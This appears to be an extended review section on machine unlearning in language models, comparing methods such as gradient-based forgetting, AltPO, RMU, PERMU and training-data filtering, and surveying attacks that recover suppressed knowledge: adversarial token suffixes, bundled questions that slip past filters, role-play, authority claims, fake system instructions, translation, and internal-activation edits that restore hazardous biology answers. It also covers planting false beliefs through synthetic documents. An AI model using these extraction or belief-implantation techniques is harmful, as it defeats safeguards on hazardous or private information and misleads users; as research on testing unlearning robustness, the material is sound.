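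*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) explains why gradient ascent, or training in reverse, works badly for making a model forget a novel, although it is the obvious method. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the model for predicting "Harry" mainly damages its understanding of the phrase "my name is". If the text says that Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer.

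They instead trained the model towards generic predictions, the words a model would predict if it had never been trained on the books. To estimate these, they first made an over-trained copy of Llama-2-7B by training it three more times on the books and synthetic discussions of them. This copy brings up Harry Potter with almost no cue, for instance continuing "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Any word that scores higher in the copy than in the original model is probably tied to the books.

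They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive expressions from the text, each with a neutral substitute. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". A program made these swaps throughout the books, and the original model predicted each next word of the neutral version. The two sources combine in one formula:

generic score = n − α × max(0, r − n)

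In this formula, n is the original model's score for a word after the neutral text, and r is the over-trained copy's score for the same word after the real text. Each model later converts these raw scores into probabilities. The value of α was 5.

Suppose the neutral version of "Harry Potter studies …" is "Jon Parker studies …". If "magic" has n = 2 and r = 7, its generic score is 2 − 5 × (7 − 2) = −23. If "art" has n = 3 and r = 2, nothing is subtracted because r is below n, and its score stays at 3. "Art" has the higher score, so fine-tuning trains the model to continue the original words, "Harry Potter studies", with "art". The real name has to stay in the input, or the model would learn something about Jon Parker and still continue "Harry Potter" with "magic".

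Swapping names can also teach the model nonsense. For example, it would learn from "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" that Harry introduces himself as Jon. The program therefore ignores a replaced term after its first appearance in each block of text.

In the experiment, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero (to four decimal places) within 120 training steps, while the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. On 300 prompts meant to draw out knowledge of the books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its score fell by no more than about 2.6 points on any general benchmark. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the model's original training.

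Both parts of the method mattered. Without the dictionary, it failed on prompts as simple as "Harry Potter's best friends are". With the dictionary alone, Eldan and Russinovich could match the full method's familiarity score, but general performance suffered more. They also doubt that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas.

### What testers found afterwards

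Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. The model still gave "Mudblood" as the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents, and still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. They judged that the leaks revealed nothing beyond what Wikipedia covers, and they published the weights so that others could look for more.

Asking questions in another language can get around this kind of forgetting. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes a model that seemed to have forgotten Harry Potter but, when asked in Russian, correctly named J.K. Rowling as the author and described Dumbledore as a character in her novels.

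In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) automated the search for leaks. Their program adds a string of random tokens to a question, then repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to reply "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is". It stops when the model's answer contains a reference that is unique to the series and absent from the question. The table gives the percentage of about 250 prompts that produced such a reference.

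| Model | Original, plain prompt | After forgetting, plain prompt | After forgetting, with added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 |

To and Le conclude that the models were concealing the books rather than forgetting them. That is probably right for the two models in the lower rows, which often gave correct details that were not in the question. But To and Le did not run the search on the original models, or on one that had never been trained on the books, so the table can't show how much of the knowledge survived. The search steers any model towards Harry Potter, which may be why the last figure for Llama-3.1-8B is higher than the original model's. A smaller model, OPT-2.7B, never referred to Harry Potter before forgetting, but did so on 5.2 per cent of prompts after forgetting when the program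 added its tokens.

### Plausible false answers

Eldan and Russinovich replaced single words, while *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) introduces AltPO, a method that replaces whole answers. Methods that only make the right answer less likely give the model no guidance on what to say instead, and it often produces nonsense. AltPO was meant to fix this. Training the model to say "I don't know" gives it guidance, but that reply is so unlike its usual answers that the training tends to be unstable.

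In AltPO, the model writes its own falsehoods. A prompt gives it a question and the true answer, and asks for a plausible answer with the facts changed. For Ragna Tveiten's birthplace, it might write "Lisbon". Fine-tuning then minimises:

loss = −(2 ÷ β) × ln S(β × ln A − β × ln T) + w × L_retain

A is the false answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and T is the same ratio for the true answer. The function S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the two ratios. L_retain is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and w is its weight.

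At the start both ratios are 1, so with β = 1 the first part of the loss is 2 × ln 2, or 1.39. If "Lisbon" becomes twice as probable and "Bergen" half as probable, this part drops to 0.45. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the false answer more probable, the true one less probable, or both.

On TOFU's largest forget set, AltPO reached a forget quality of 0.74 with Llama-2 and left model utility unchanged at 0.62. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which only makes the true answer less likely, scored similarly, with 0.68 and 0.64. Mekala and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge whether each reply about a forgotten author was sensible and consistent with the question. AltPO scored 0.86, NPO 0.20 and a retrained reference model 1.0. So despite its good forget quality, the NPO model gave mostly nonsensical replies about the forgotten authors.

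### Scrambled representations and damaged names

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, supplies no alternative answer. It corrupts the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss as:

loss = average of ‖h − c × u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖k − k₀‖² over the retain set

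At one chosen layer, h is the list of numbers the model computes for a token of forget-set text, and k is the list for a token of retain-set text. k₀ is the original model's list for the same retain-set token. The list u, made of random numbers chosen once and scaled to length 1, gives the target's direction, and c sets the target's distance from zero. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences.

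The first part pushes the representations of hazardous text towards the same random target whether the text concerns a virus or a toxin, so the later layers have little to work with. The second part keeps ordinary text close to its original representation. RMU doesn't teach the model any particular falsehood. (The next section covers how AltPO and RMU hold up under attack.)

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, take a further approach called PERMU, which resembles ECO because it adds noise to a question's embeddings. ECO does this whenever a user asks a forbidden question, but PERMU does it only during training. It first finds the tokens whose embeddings affect the model's output most, which are usually names, and adds noise to the top 40 per cent. The model processes both the intact question and the damaged one. PERMU then computes a target for every possible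 next token:

target = p_damaged − C × p_intact

Finally, it fine-tunes the model to produce this target when given the intact question. C was 0.1 in the main experiments.

In one illustration, the model is asked which sport Lionel Messi plays. With the name intact, "soccer" has a probability of 0.83 and "football" 0.12. With the name damaged, the model can't identify Messi and predicts words that merely fit the grammar, so "the" leads with 0.57 and "soccer" is below 0.01. The training target for "soccer" is then about −0.08. A negative target makes training lower a token's probability, and this also happens to "football", a synonym that a method aimed at one exact answer could easily miss.

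On TOFU's middle-sized forget set, PERMU cut the average probability of the true answers to 39 per cent with Llama-2-7B. The figure was 79 per cent for the best of the other methods tested and 15 per cent for the retrained model, which had never seen those answers. When the questions were reworded, the figures were 32 per cent for PERMU, 53 for the best alternative and 12 for the retrained model. PERMU therefore produced much more forgetting than the other methods, but still much less than retraining. It also removed some knowledge of the other invented authors. The overlap with correct answers about them was 83 per cent, compared with 92 for the retrained model.

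Facts that follow from the forgotten one were much harder to suppress. A model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is should also fail to give the son's birthday. On such questions, the small model Phi-1.3B still scored 84 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer after PERMU, while the retrained model scored 49. A plain instruction to act as if it had never known the subject gave a score of 80, slightly better than PERMU. On questions that used another name for the same person, the instruction did much better, scoring 64 to PERMU's 86, but it also damaged general performance more. Changing the weights therefore does not guarantee that forgetting will spread further than it does with a prompt.

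The standard version of PERMU takes about 156 seconds per training step, compared with 23 for a version of gradient ascent. Wang, Jing and colleagues got similar results on TOFU in 24 seconds per step by damaging the fictional authors' names directly, without measuring which tokens mattered most.

### Training a model to imitate its prompted self

A prompt can also serve as a source of training targets. In Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, the models answer questions about images and have to forget private facts that the images can bring out. Their method, VGID, uses two copies of one model. The first copy, the teacher, has fixed weights and receives each question with an instruction to forget and a corrupted image. The second copy, the student, receives the normal question and image, and training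 adjusts its weights until it answers as the teacher does:

loss = α × KL(teacher, student) on the forget set + β × KL(original, student) on the retain set

KL measures how far the student's output probabilities are from the ones it should imitate, and is zero when they match. The method doesn't require writing false answers in advance, because the teacher's probabilities supply the targets.

An instruction alone lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's overlap with the true answers only from 0.571 to 0.462, because the image still revealed the private facts. Corrupting the image as well lowered it to 0.109. The most effective corruption replaced the whole image with random noise, so the student learned to answer as if it couldn't see who was in the picture.

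Chen and colleagues then prompted the model to override the forgetting instruction. The table shows how much the model's answers overlap with the true answers about the forgotten material, where lower is better.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Normal question | With the override prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.462 | 0.518 |
| VGID | 0.200 | 0.220 |

The override undid about half of the instruction's effect but only about a twentieth of VGID's. This shows that the behaviour had moved into the weights, where there is no hidden prefix for a contrary instruction to cancel. It is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, because Lee and colleagues' bilingual model also learned to imitate a model without Korean and then relearned Korean quickly. The override experiment did not test relearning.

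The training also did a lot of damage to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its accuracy at filling in blanks about people it was supposed to remember fell from 16.2 to 1.0 per cent, and its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 66.5 to 43.7 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved at filling in blanks and lost less than one point on multiple choice. The method may need a larger model, but the two models also differ in other ways.

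### Documents from a world where the falsehood is true

The methods so far train on individual questions or passages. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on a large body of text supporting a false claim. The method begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then plans, writes and revises different kinds of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

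They tested 24 false claims, one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, so nothing in its training contradicted them. Others changed a real event covered in its training data, such as a golfer's decision about joining a rival tour. The claims also included subtle technical errors and blatant ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For comparison, the researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. They also tried AlphaEdit, which edits selected weights directly, but it did badly throughout.

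When the model wasn't challenged, prompts and documents worked about equally well. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested for it indirectly by having the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and looking for signs of the higher temperature. Both approaches usually produced answers consistent with the false claims, except when a claim was blatantly wrong.

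The researchers then tested whether the models would give up the false claim when challenged. In one test, they told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, and that it should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model had to find the error in a text that repeated the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns of conversation. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while those trained on documents mostly kept it, and some of these tried to persuade Claude with supporting details from the invented world. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, also kept the false claims when the researchers had it think longer before answering.

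Blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained on a false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The true law was evidently still in the model, and a different kind of question could elicit it.

The false claims that contradict real events are the closest match to forgetting. If the same training made a model answer "Lisbon" for Tveiten's birthplace, a user probably couldn't get "Bergen" by arguing with it or telling it that its training was false. That is much stronger suppression than any prompt achieved in these tests. But Slocum and colleagues measured how firmly training implants a falsehood, and say they did not focus on attacks designed to extract the fact it replaced.

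### Leaving the material out from the start

The clearest comparison is with a model that never read the material. *Deep Ignorance* trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Its filter flags documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter version deletes all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the total. In the other version, for the final stage of training, a classifier reads the flagged documents and puts the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training and had no apparent effect on scores on general benchmarks.

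The developers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the models still did worse on WMDP's biology questions than the unfiltered model. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards added after training. One of these is circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the developers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models didn't regain any biology knowledge that way, as one would expect if they had none to recover.

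Circuit breaking also helped filtered models resist hazardous facts supplied in the prompt, but no combination of safeguards held when a model was both fine-tuned and given such facts. The developers concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for an attacker who already has the equipment, and suggest that good training data would be harder to get. A more basic limit of filtering as a way to make models forget is that developers have to know before training what to leave out.

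Slocum and colleagues note that the same team also explored using false documents to corrupt hazardous knowledge. The main experiments in *Deep Ignorance* compare filtering with only circuit breaking and its variants, so they don't show whether false documents would add protection.

### Forgotten words as triggers

A model may need to answer a harmless question that contains a word from the forget set. Dang and colleagues tested this by replacing one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in WMDP's forget set. The new option should have been easy to rule out, but Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell relative to the original model, by 19 per cent after RMU and by 28 to 58 per cent after six methods based on preference training, including versions of NPO.

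They compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons a model's training data so that a chosen word makes it misbehave. Unlearning does something similar by accident. RMU, for example, trains the model to produce a scrambled representation for text from the forget set. The model can learn to associate that representation with individual words, which then disrupt any question that contains them. A larger c in RMU's loss, which moves the random target further out, made the problem worse. On this account, the knowledge is still in the weights, and the training has only taught the model to suppress it when certain words appear.

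Their remedy, random noise augmentation, adds a little noise to the representations that training on the retain set is meant to preserve, so the model learns to tolerate small disturbances. For methods like RMU, this recovered an average of 66 per cent of the lost accuracy, though only 34 per cent for RMU itself. For the preference methods, the average was 52 per cent, with results from 18.5 to 91 per cent. Scores on WMDP and the normal MMLU questions hardly changed. Too much noise lowered accuracy again.

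Dang and colleagues also derive an approximate probability that the added noise cancels the effect of a forgotten word:

P = 1/2 − (1 ÷ π) × arctan(√(η ÷ ν) ÷ (1 + g))

Here η is the variance of the disturbance that the word causes, ν is the variance of the added noise, and g is the factor by which the word increases the model's sensitivity. If η and ν are equal and g is 1, P is 0.35. Four times as much noise raises P to 0.42, but P can never exceed 0.5. The formula assumes that both disturbances are small and random, so the evidence for the remedy comes mainly from the experiments. The remedy does not erase the knowledge, as they acknowledge. They did not test AltPO, so it is unknown whether training on plausible false answers creates the same kind of trigger.

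### The cost of teaching falsehoods

A model is expected to guess wrongly about material it has forgotten, but Mekala and colleagues warn that a model trained on one false answer per question may repeat it confidently and so spread misinformation. They therefore generate several false answers for each question, which leaves the model unsure which to give. They suggest that operators could then withhold low-confidence answers. But if a system did this only for the forgotten authors, the refusals would again reveal the deletion.

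Some of the false outputs reported in these papers would matter if they concerned real people. One of TOFU's invented authors is known for French literature. After unlearning with PERMU, the model's answer was that he wrote mainly erotica, and when the question was reworded, its answer was that he was best known for mythology. Eldan and Russinovich's model generated text that attributed Hogwarts to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough, a real novelist. Someone who asks a company to delete their data may be worse off if the model then generates a false career for them.

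False documents carry the largest risk because they change the widest range of answers. In early versions, Slocum and colleagues' models brought up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions, so the researchers mixed in ordinary web pages and marked each synthetic document with a tag. Even with these precautions, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A false birthplace is convincing because the model's related answers change to match it, but the same effect would also put the wrong temperature into the software for an oven.

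## Attack experiments: does the suppression hold?

Attackers can often recover a suppressed fact just by changing how they ask for it. Filters that check only the question have failed almost completely in some tests. Methods that change the weights also leaked suppressed facts in most of the attacks described below. However, a model that had never learned the facts might have guessed some of them, and only one of these studies measured how often that happens.

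### Getting a question past the filter

ECO adds noise to a question's embeddings only if its classifier flags the question, so an attacker who misleads the classifier reaches the unaltered model. In *Robust LLM Unlearning via Post Judgment and Multi-Round Thinking*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of attack on systems that filter questions this way, adding text before the question and bundling a forbidden question with harmless ones. In the worst case, the added text increased leakage about invented people 1,150-fold, and bundling raised accuracy on hazardous knowledge from 24.9 to 67.0 per cent.

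The first figure is so large partly because leakage started near zero. If it measures a probability, which can't exceed 1, the starting value must have been below 0.0009. For scale, Liu and colleagues found that a model with ECO's noise gave TOFU's true answers an average probability of 0.0003. A 1,150-fold increase would raise that to about 0.35, more than twice the 0.15 their retrained model gave.

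Untreated models averaged 64.3 per cent on biology in Liu and colleagues' tests, so an accuracy of 67.0 per cent suggests that bundling cancelled the filter's effect more or less completely.

Any filter that makes one decision per prompt has trouble with bundled questions. Suppose a user asks where Ragna Tveiten was born and adds two questions about Henrik Ibsen in the same message. If the filter flags the message, the noise may spoil the answers about Ibsen, but if it doesn't, the model also answers the question about Tveiten. *SepS* (2025) cites an earlier finding that ECO fails to tell questions to suppress from questions to answer when they share a prompt, and that NPO, which changes the weights and has no filter, fails too.

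### Checking the answer too

Chen, Cao and colleagues propose a defence called PoRT, which judges the question and the answer together because a disguised question may look harmless, but an answer that contains "Bergen" is easier to recognise.

PoRT first prompts the model with worked examples of cleaning up questions. The model follows these to remove irrelevant text, rewrite the user's question plainly and draft an answer. A classifier then checks the cleaned question and the draft. If it flags a problem or has low confidence, the model has to reconsider its answer.

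According to a PaperNotes summary of the paper, the model splits a bundled message into numbered questions, so the classifier can reject the answer about Tveiten and keep the two about Ibsen. The classifier labels each answer acceptable, unacceptable or "abstain", which it uses when its confidence is below 0.97. The model rewrites any answer labelled unacceptable or "abstain", and the classifier checks it again. Once every answer passes, the model combines them into one reply.

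The summary also gives a formula for the cost. If one pass through the model takes time t, the expected time per question is:

expected time = t + p × (1 − r) × t + (1 − p) × t = (2 − p × r) × t

Every question needs at least one pass, and forbidden questions and harmless ones that the classifier wrongly flags need a second. If the share of harmless questions, p, is 0.9 and the classifier's accuracy, r, is 0.995, the average is 1.10 passes. In the experiments, PoRT took 6.56 per cent longer than ECO when a tenth of the questions were forbidden, and 0.91 per cent longer when one in a thousand was.

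The formula assumes that one rewrite is enough. Even then, the time per question doubles if every question is forbidden, as might happen during an attack. The delay could also reveal which topics are forbidden, since a user might notice that questions about Tveiten take twice as long as questions about other novelists.

To find out which parts of PoRT matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and attacked with meaningless text before each question. The test used TOFU's largest forget set and an overall forgetting score on which a retrained model gets 0.96:

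| Version | Forgetting score | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full PoRT | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Without cleaning the question | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Without rewriting the answer | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Judging the question alone | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The last row supports the main idea. A classifier that reads only the question misses forbidden questions and blocks harmless ones, which lowers utility. According to the summary, cleaning is the most critical step, but removing the rewriting step did more harm than removing cleaning.

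According to the summary, PoRT's forgetting score stayed above 0.83 under attack and its accuracy on hazardous questions stayed near 25 per cent. Its developers had these attacks in mind when they designed it. They can add examples to the cleaning prompt to counter new attacks, but only after someone has discovered those attacks.

### In-context unlearning under hostile questions

The original tests of ICUL repeated the forgotten question word for word. Wang and colleagues tested altered questions in their work on CAP, which writes a new prefix for each question. They used adversarial questions from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge. Some gave the model a role to play, replaced words with synonyms, or added text before or after the question. Others used multiple choice, supplied examples, or asked for the fact in reverse.

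ICUL's forgetting weakened under these attacks. Wang and colleagues think this happened because its prompt contains false answers to the original questions but nothing that resembles the hostile versions. Methods that change the weights were also vulnerable. CAP held up better, which they attribute to the way it fits each prefix to the question it receives.

The comparison measures how much of the true answer appears in the model's reply, with and without the attack. It favours CAP in one respect, because the hostile questions come from a standard set that nobody adapted to CAP. An attacker who knew about the hidden prefix could try to make the model ignore it. Liu and colleagues' noise avoids this weakness because it contains no instruction to override, but an attacker can still get a question past their classifier.

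### Six methods, one test

Studies of unlearning often use different models and scores, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to the same copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which they had fine-tuned on all of TOFU's invented authors. ICUL and SPUL work through the prompt, with SPUL adding trained embeddings to it. The other four methods change the weights. AltPO trains the model on plausible false answers, RMU scrambles its internal representations, and NPO and a simplified version, SimNPO, make the true answers less likely.

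The table shows forget quality for forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 questions.

| Method | 40 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two prompt methods collapse as the forget set grows. But forget quality is a p-value, so it also depends on the number of questions. For small values, the relationship is roughly:

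forget quality ≈ 2 × e^(−n × D²)

In this formula, n is the number of questions and D is the largest gap between the two models' distributions of truth ratios. Solving for D gives ICUL a gap of about 0.20 with 40 questions, 0.125 with 200 and 0.12 with 400. As the forget set grew, the test became better at detecting a difference, even though ICUL's gap from the retrained model shrank. SPUL's gap also shrank, from about 0.22 to 0.14.

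Comparisons within one column are still fair, and in those comparisons the prompt methods did worse. With 400 questions, NPO's gap was about 0.04, a third of ICUL's. SPUL also badly damaged the answers the model should keep. Its model utility was about 0.23, compared with 0.445 for ICUL and 0.48 to 0.53 for the methods that change the weights.

### Attacks on the four fine-tuned models

Gupta and colleagues then attacked the four models whose weights had been changed. They left out the two prompt methods because of the near-zero scores on the larger forget sets. But the attacks used the smallest set, on which ICUL scored 0.405, well above the usual pass mark of 0.05. The study therefore doesn't show whether ICUL would have leaked more or less than the others.

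A second language model ran the attacks. It wrote a hostile prompt, and if the attack failed, it revised the prompt and tried again. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2025) had already described an automated attack that searches for text to add after a question until the forgotten knowledge returns. In the newer study, a third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

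Eight types of attack on 40 questions gave 320 results per method. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

| Type of attack | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a role | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Claiming authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Imitating system instructions | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Asking directly | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Posing a hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
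| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Text to complete | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| All eight types together | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

The untreated model averaged 87.5 per cent, so by this measure unlearning achieved very little. The order of the top three methods is not meaningful, because their scores differ by less than three points and all 40 questions concern the same two authors.

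Direct questions succeeded about as often as most types of disguised question, so these models might have revealed much of the same information to someone who wasn't attacking them. Forget quality might miss this because it compares the probabilities of prepared answers and doesn't evaluate the text the model writes.

The threshold of 0.2 is low, and the judge makes mistakes. A person who didn't know the judge's scores checked ten replies and agreed with its verdict on seven. In two of the other three, the model gave a plausible but wrong answer and the judge counted it as a leak. In the third, the reply revealed the fact but scored 0.190, just under the threshold. With ten cases, the true rate of agreement could be from about 35 to 93 per cent.

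Across all 1,280 replies, the judge's scores correlated strongly with word overlap (0.924, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This is only limited reassurance, because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one, as in "Ragna Tveiten was born in Lisbon", where only one word is wrong.

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any hostile wording. Only 2.95 per cent of the replies counted as leaks, but the test could have missed most of what the models revealed if they replied in the language of the question. It counted a leak only if the reply overlapped enough with the reference answer, and a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with an English reference. The leak rates fit this explanation, at 10 per cent in German, 5 in Spanish and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The low overall rate therefore may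 not conflict with the earlier report of a model that denied knowing Harry Potter in English and discussed him in Russian.

### What an ignorant model would have said

Gupta and colleagues illustrate SimNPO's failure with a question about where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.999, but the model correctly answered Kuwait City when the attacker claimed an academic purpose. However, "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", so a model that had never read about him might well have given the same answer.

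Attacks therefore need a baseline: the success rate of the same attacks on a retrained model. With that number, a tester can estimate how much of the effect of training on the forget set has survived:

surviving share = (unlearned − retrained) ÷ (untreated − retrained)

The attack success rate was 72.8 per cent for NPO and 87.5 per cent for the untreated model. How well NPO worked depends on what the rate would have been for the retrained model. If it would have been 20 per cent, then 78 per cent of the gap between the untreated and retrained models remained after NPO (52.8 ÷ 67.5), and NPO did little. At 60 per cent, the remaining share would be 47 per cent. At 72.8 per cent, it would be zero, and NPO worked perfectly, at least against these attacks.

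Gupta and colleagues don't report that figure, which matters all the more because their two main results appear to conflict. The high forget quality means the unlearned models were hard to tell from the retrained one, but the high attack success rate means they were much like the untreated one. Both could be true if most attacks also appear to succeed on the retrained model, because the judge accepts wrong answers or some facts are easy to guess. More likely, the attacks did recover some real knowledge, but these results can't show how much.

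Cong and colleagues included a retrained model in their attacks on TOFU's smallest forget set. In one attack, the prompt gives two true facts about a forgotten author before asking for a third. In another, the user gives two facts, the model acknowledges them, and the user asks the question in the next turn. They also wrote 232 questions that each asked about a forgotten author and a remembered one. The table shows how much the replies overlapped with the true answers about the forgotten authors, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient difference trains in reverse on the forget set and normally on the retain set. EASE is Cong and colleagues' own method, which uses two helper models.

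| Model | Bundled question | Facts in the prompt | Facts in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Retrained | 0.282 | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| Gradient difference | 0.336 | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| NPO | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.266 |
| SimNPO | 0.365 | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| EASE | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.251 |

The retrained model never saw these authors in training, yet it scored 0.411 and 0.429 when the attacker supplied related facts. Some of that comes from shared phrasing, and some may come from sensible inference. Gradient difference scored 0.439, but its surviving share is 29 per cent in the first attack with supplied facts and about zero in the conversation, so the score alone makes the leakage look worse than it is.

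SimNPO did fail. Its surviving share was 77 per cent when the facts were in the prompt. In the conversation it scored slightly higher than the untreated model, so two sentences of background cancelled the unlearning. An attacker would already have to know those two facts, which is realistic when the target has a public career.

The table also shows the opposite failure, in which a model avoids the true answers more than a model that never learned them would. Cong and colleagues define successful forgetting as matching the retrained model, but in both attacks with supplied facts, EASE scored far below that model and NPO scored well below it. They nevertheless treat lower scores as better and present EASE as the most robust method. In one of their examples, EASE changed the author's name to "Basil Mahfruz" and credited him with an invented prize. A user who received that reply would have good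 reason to suspect interference.

On the bundled questions, the NPO model's answers about the remembered authors overlapped less with the true answers (0.165) than the untreated model's did (0.255). In one example, it refused the part about the forgotten author and ignored the other part. The other methods in the table stayed close to the untreated model on the remembered authors, so unlearning doesn't have to make a model worse at answering the harmless half of a bundled question.

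These small differences come from 40 questions for the attacks with supplied facts, without repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. The large gap between SimNPO and EASE is unlikely to be due to chance, but methods with similar scores could easily change rank.

### Why RMU looks robust in one study and leaky in another

RMU had the highest attack success rate of the four methods in Gupta and colleagues' study, but it was among the most robust in an earlier study by Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025). *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. The attack prompts turned each question into a conversation or a poem, translated it, put irrelevant text in front of it, removed its technical terms, or replaced those terms with letters.

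Zephyr-7B scored 66.5 per cent before unlearning. After unlearning with RMU, it scored between 26 and 34 per cent on all 18 altered versions of the questions, measured by the answer letter it gave the highest probability. After unlearning with another method, ELM, it scored 30 per cent before the attack. Putting irrelevant text in front of the question raised this score to 39 per cent in two languages and to 57.3 per cent in a third. The attack also worked on ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3, so ELM had left much of the knowledge intact and accessible.

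The two studies differ in what the model must forget. RMU was built to scramble a model's response to a whole field, such as hazardous biology, but in TOFU it has to hide 40 answers about two people while preserving very similar answers about 198 others. Even before the attacks, RMU had the lowest forget quality of the four weight-changing methods on every TOFU forget set.

The format of the answers matters as well. A WMDP question asks for one of four letters, and only 37 per cent of the RMU model's replies consisted of a letter. Of those, 39 per cent were right. Jang and colleagues treated every other reply as a blind guess worth 25 per cent, which gives:

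0.37 × 39 + 0.63 × 25 ≈ 30 per cent

The average of 30 therefore combines answers that were noticeably better than chance with replies that the test couldn't parse. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice tests can hide what an unlearned model would write in its own words. Gupta and colleagues' RMU results fit this warning, because the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time on multiple choice and 95 per cent on text completion.

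The attacks also differed: Jang and colleagues scored each rewording separately, with one attempt per question, whereas Gupta and colleagues let the attacking model revise its prompts after a failure, which is closer to what a determined person would do. But repeated attempts also help a model that is only guessing. If it guesses correctly a quarter of the time, eight independent attempts will include at least one correct answer in 90 per cent of cases. This is another reason to run the same attack on a retrained model.

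The two results can both be right, because RMU may withstand simple rewording of biology questions and still fail to stop a persistent attacker from extracting recently learned biographies. Neither result shows how RMU would do on open-ended biology questions under a persistent attack, the case that matters most for hazardous knowledge.

Robustness in Jang and colleagues' tests could also be a side effect of general damage to the models. The altered prompts had little effect on four of the other methods, but those methods had lowered the models' scores on a short test of general knowledge. A model that has become worse at answering questions in general will also be harder to attack.

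An attacker with access to the model's internals has far stronger options than rewording prompts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment that cancelled certain patterns in an unlearned model's internal activity without changing its weights. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions returned to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning.

### When harmless rewording changes the score

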